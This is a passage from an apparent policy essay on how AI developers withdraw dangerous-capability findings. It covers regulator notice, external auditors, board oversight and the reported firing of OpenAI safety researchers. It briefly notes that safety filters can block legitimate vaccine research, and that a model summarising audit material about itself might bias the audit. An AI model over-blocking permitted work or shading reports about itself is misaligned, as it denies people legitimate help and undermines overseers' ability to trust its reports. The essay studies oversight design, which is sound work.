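A regulator could require developers to give notice before acting on a retraction. The notice would identify the old finding, the new one, the reason for the change and the safeguards the developer wants to remove. The developer would keep those safeguards until an external reviewer had finished examining the retraction, and would preserve the model, the grader and the transcripts. The regulator would publish both findings side by side, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Under European drug law, a doctor's suspicion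 that a drug caused harm stays on record even when the drug's sponsor disagrees.

The review would take roughly a working week if three biologists each spent ten minutes on each of the 200 answers, or about 33 hours apiece. Writing new questions for a rerun takes longer, so a regulator could ask developers to leave a reserve set with a third party in advance. A deadline would protect developers from slow reviewers, but it should start only when the developer has handed over the records, so that the developer can't use up the time by delaying.

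Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as when a filter against weapons work stops a vaccine researcher. During the review, the developer could give vetted researchers access to what they need and keep the filter for everyone else.

Companies may object that penalties would lead them to hide their mistakes, which is a reasonable worry when a correction would make the developer look worse. Suppose disclosing such an error brings a $1 million fine, and a hidden error has a 20% chance of being discovered. A company that considers only the fines will hide the error unless the fine for concealment is above $5 million. A regulator can avoid this problem by not fining errors that developers disclose promptly and penalizing only concealment, destruction of records and early removal of safeguards.

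A developer withdrawing a finding of danger does not need the same encouragement, because it gains from the withdrawal. But strict rules for lifting a High rating could make developers reluctant to give one. A quick review reduces this reluctance but does not remove it, so regulators would also have to inspect some models that developers had cleared. As far as is known, nobody has measured how strongly either incentive influences AI developers.

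### Who may overturn a finding

The people inside a company who can withdraw a finding should not benefit from withdrawing it. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee this, because the company's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A chief executive who wants to launch a model can therefore approve the retraction that allows the launch. The board can reverse the decision, but by then the company may already have relaxed the safeguards.

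A board could require its safety committee to approve any lowered risk rating before it takes effect, and exclude anyone whose bonus depends on the launch from that decision. The committee should hear from the staff who made the original finding as well as those who now think it was wrong. The board could also make launch bonuses repayable if the retraction proves unfounded, as listed companies must recover excess pay after restating their accounts. Directors who own shares also have a financial interest, especially before a share offering, so they have good reason to get an outside opinion.

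Someone outside the safety team's chain of command should check a decision to withdraw a finding. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into existing teams. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This arrangement makes one executive clearly responsible, but it also means that the researcher who made a finding and a colleague who wants to withdraw it may have the same boss.

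Anthropic has given some of this work to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can request external reviews of risk reports and, under a change of 29 April 2026, must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. This approval matters because a developer could otherwise pick the reviewer most likely to agree with it. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

The trust's new powers concern risk reports. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any power to delay a change to a threshold, restore a rating or stop the company from removing a safeguard. The trust also depends on the company's briefings to learn when a review might be needed. If every lowered rating automatically led to an external review, the trust would not have to choose between staying silent and showing distrust.

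### Auditors, secrets and access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because testing a model in isolation can miss risks. An auditor with that scope would have been more likely to notice that Anthropic's contractor platforms had no filters.

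The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the first level, which roughly matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them. They could re-mark the 200 biology answers but might not learn about another model that the same grader had cleared. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, audits therefore protect better against sincere selective checking than against determined fraud.

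Two other parts of the proposal would help with retractions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. For example, a finding that a model is below High might lapse if the developer gave the model better tools. Companies could also correct factual errors through a structured process, but could not influence the conclusions.

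Developers can fairly worry that audits would leak secrets, including the dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share, which would require care if the developer's own model wrote the summary, since that model might be the one being audited. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to break into their networks. These arrangements reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, and for a few dangerous answers the remaining risk may justify using only government reviewers.

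A reviewer who depends on a developer for access also has a reason to be lenient. METR has reviewed Anthropic under terms that let the company redact METR's findings, though METR still published some unwelcome conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an official body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies.

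Those measures would reduce the pressure, but a developer could still refuse to renew a contract. A regulator could go further and require developers to give reviewers access, or to announce when they end a reviewer's contract and explain why. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI developers and could gain work from such a system. That is a reason to look carefully at the costs, but the problem they describe is real.

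### Staff as witnesses

Employees often know things that reviewers might not think to request, such as who first doubted a result, whether a manager asked for it to be rechecked, and which results nobody rechecked. Reviewers should interview both the people who made the original finding and those who overturned it, without managers present.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and protecting those who report them. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal route suits concerns about selective checking, because an employee who watches colleagues correct real errors may feel uneasy without being able to name a broken rule. Reports made through internal channels still go to the company, so employees also need a safe way to reach its board, a regulator or an external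 reviewer.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult that can be. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

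OpenAI gave only general reasons for the firings. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

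Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting, and that the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the subject.

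The fired researchers set out their case in a four-page letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might use the firings to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors' access.

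The public evidence is not enough to confirm either account. OpenAI may have found serious violations that it cannot describe without exposing private information, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But the reasons the researchers say they heard are specific, and OpenAI has not publicly answered them in similar detail. As with a retraction, it would help to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone for the same conduct who was not working with outside investigators. An independent reviewer could compare the three cases with how the company treated similar breaches elsewhere, without publishing the files.

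The dismissals did not involve a withdrawn safety finding, and they do not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. They could still discourage employees from talking to reviewers, because employees have to consider the risk of retaliation even if it could not be proven in court. Developers could reduce that fear by putting in writing what staff may tell an external reviewer, and by having someone outside management approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently spoken to one.

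### Questions for readers

Most people will see only a short announcement. They can still ask:

- Are the old and new findings both there, with the reason for the change?
- Does the developer blame a number, a test, a rule, a threshold or an overall rating?
- Could someone outside the company reproduce the fault?
- Did the developer recheck any results it liked in the same way?
- Which safeguards will it remove, and did anyone else check the claim first?
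- What did the external reviewer see, and could the developer have blocked the review?

The first three questions have good answers for OpenAI's mathematics withdrawals, and the others hardly matter there because anyone can examine the remaining proofs. For a secret biology test, the last three matter most. A developer may leave out the answers through haste or carelessness, so their absence is weak evidence of motivated revision. But without them, readers have little reason to prefer the new finding to the old one.
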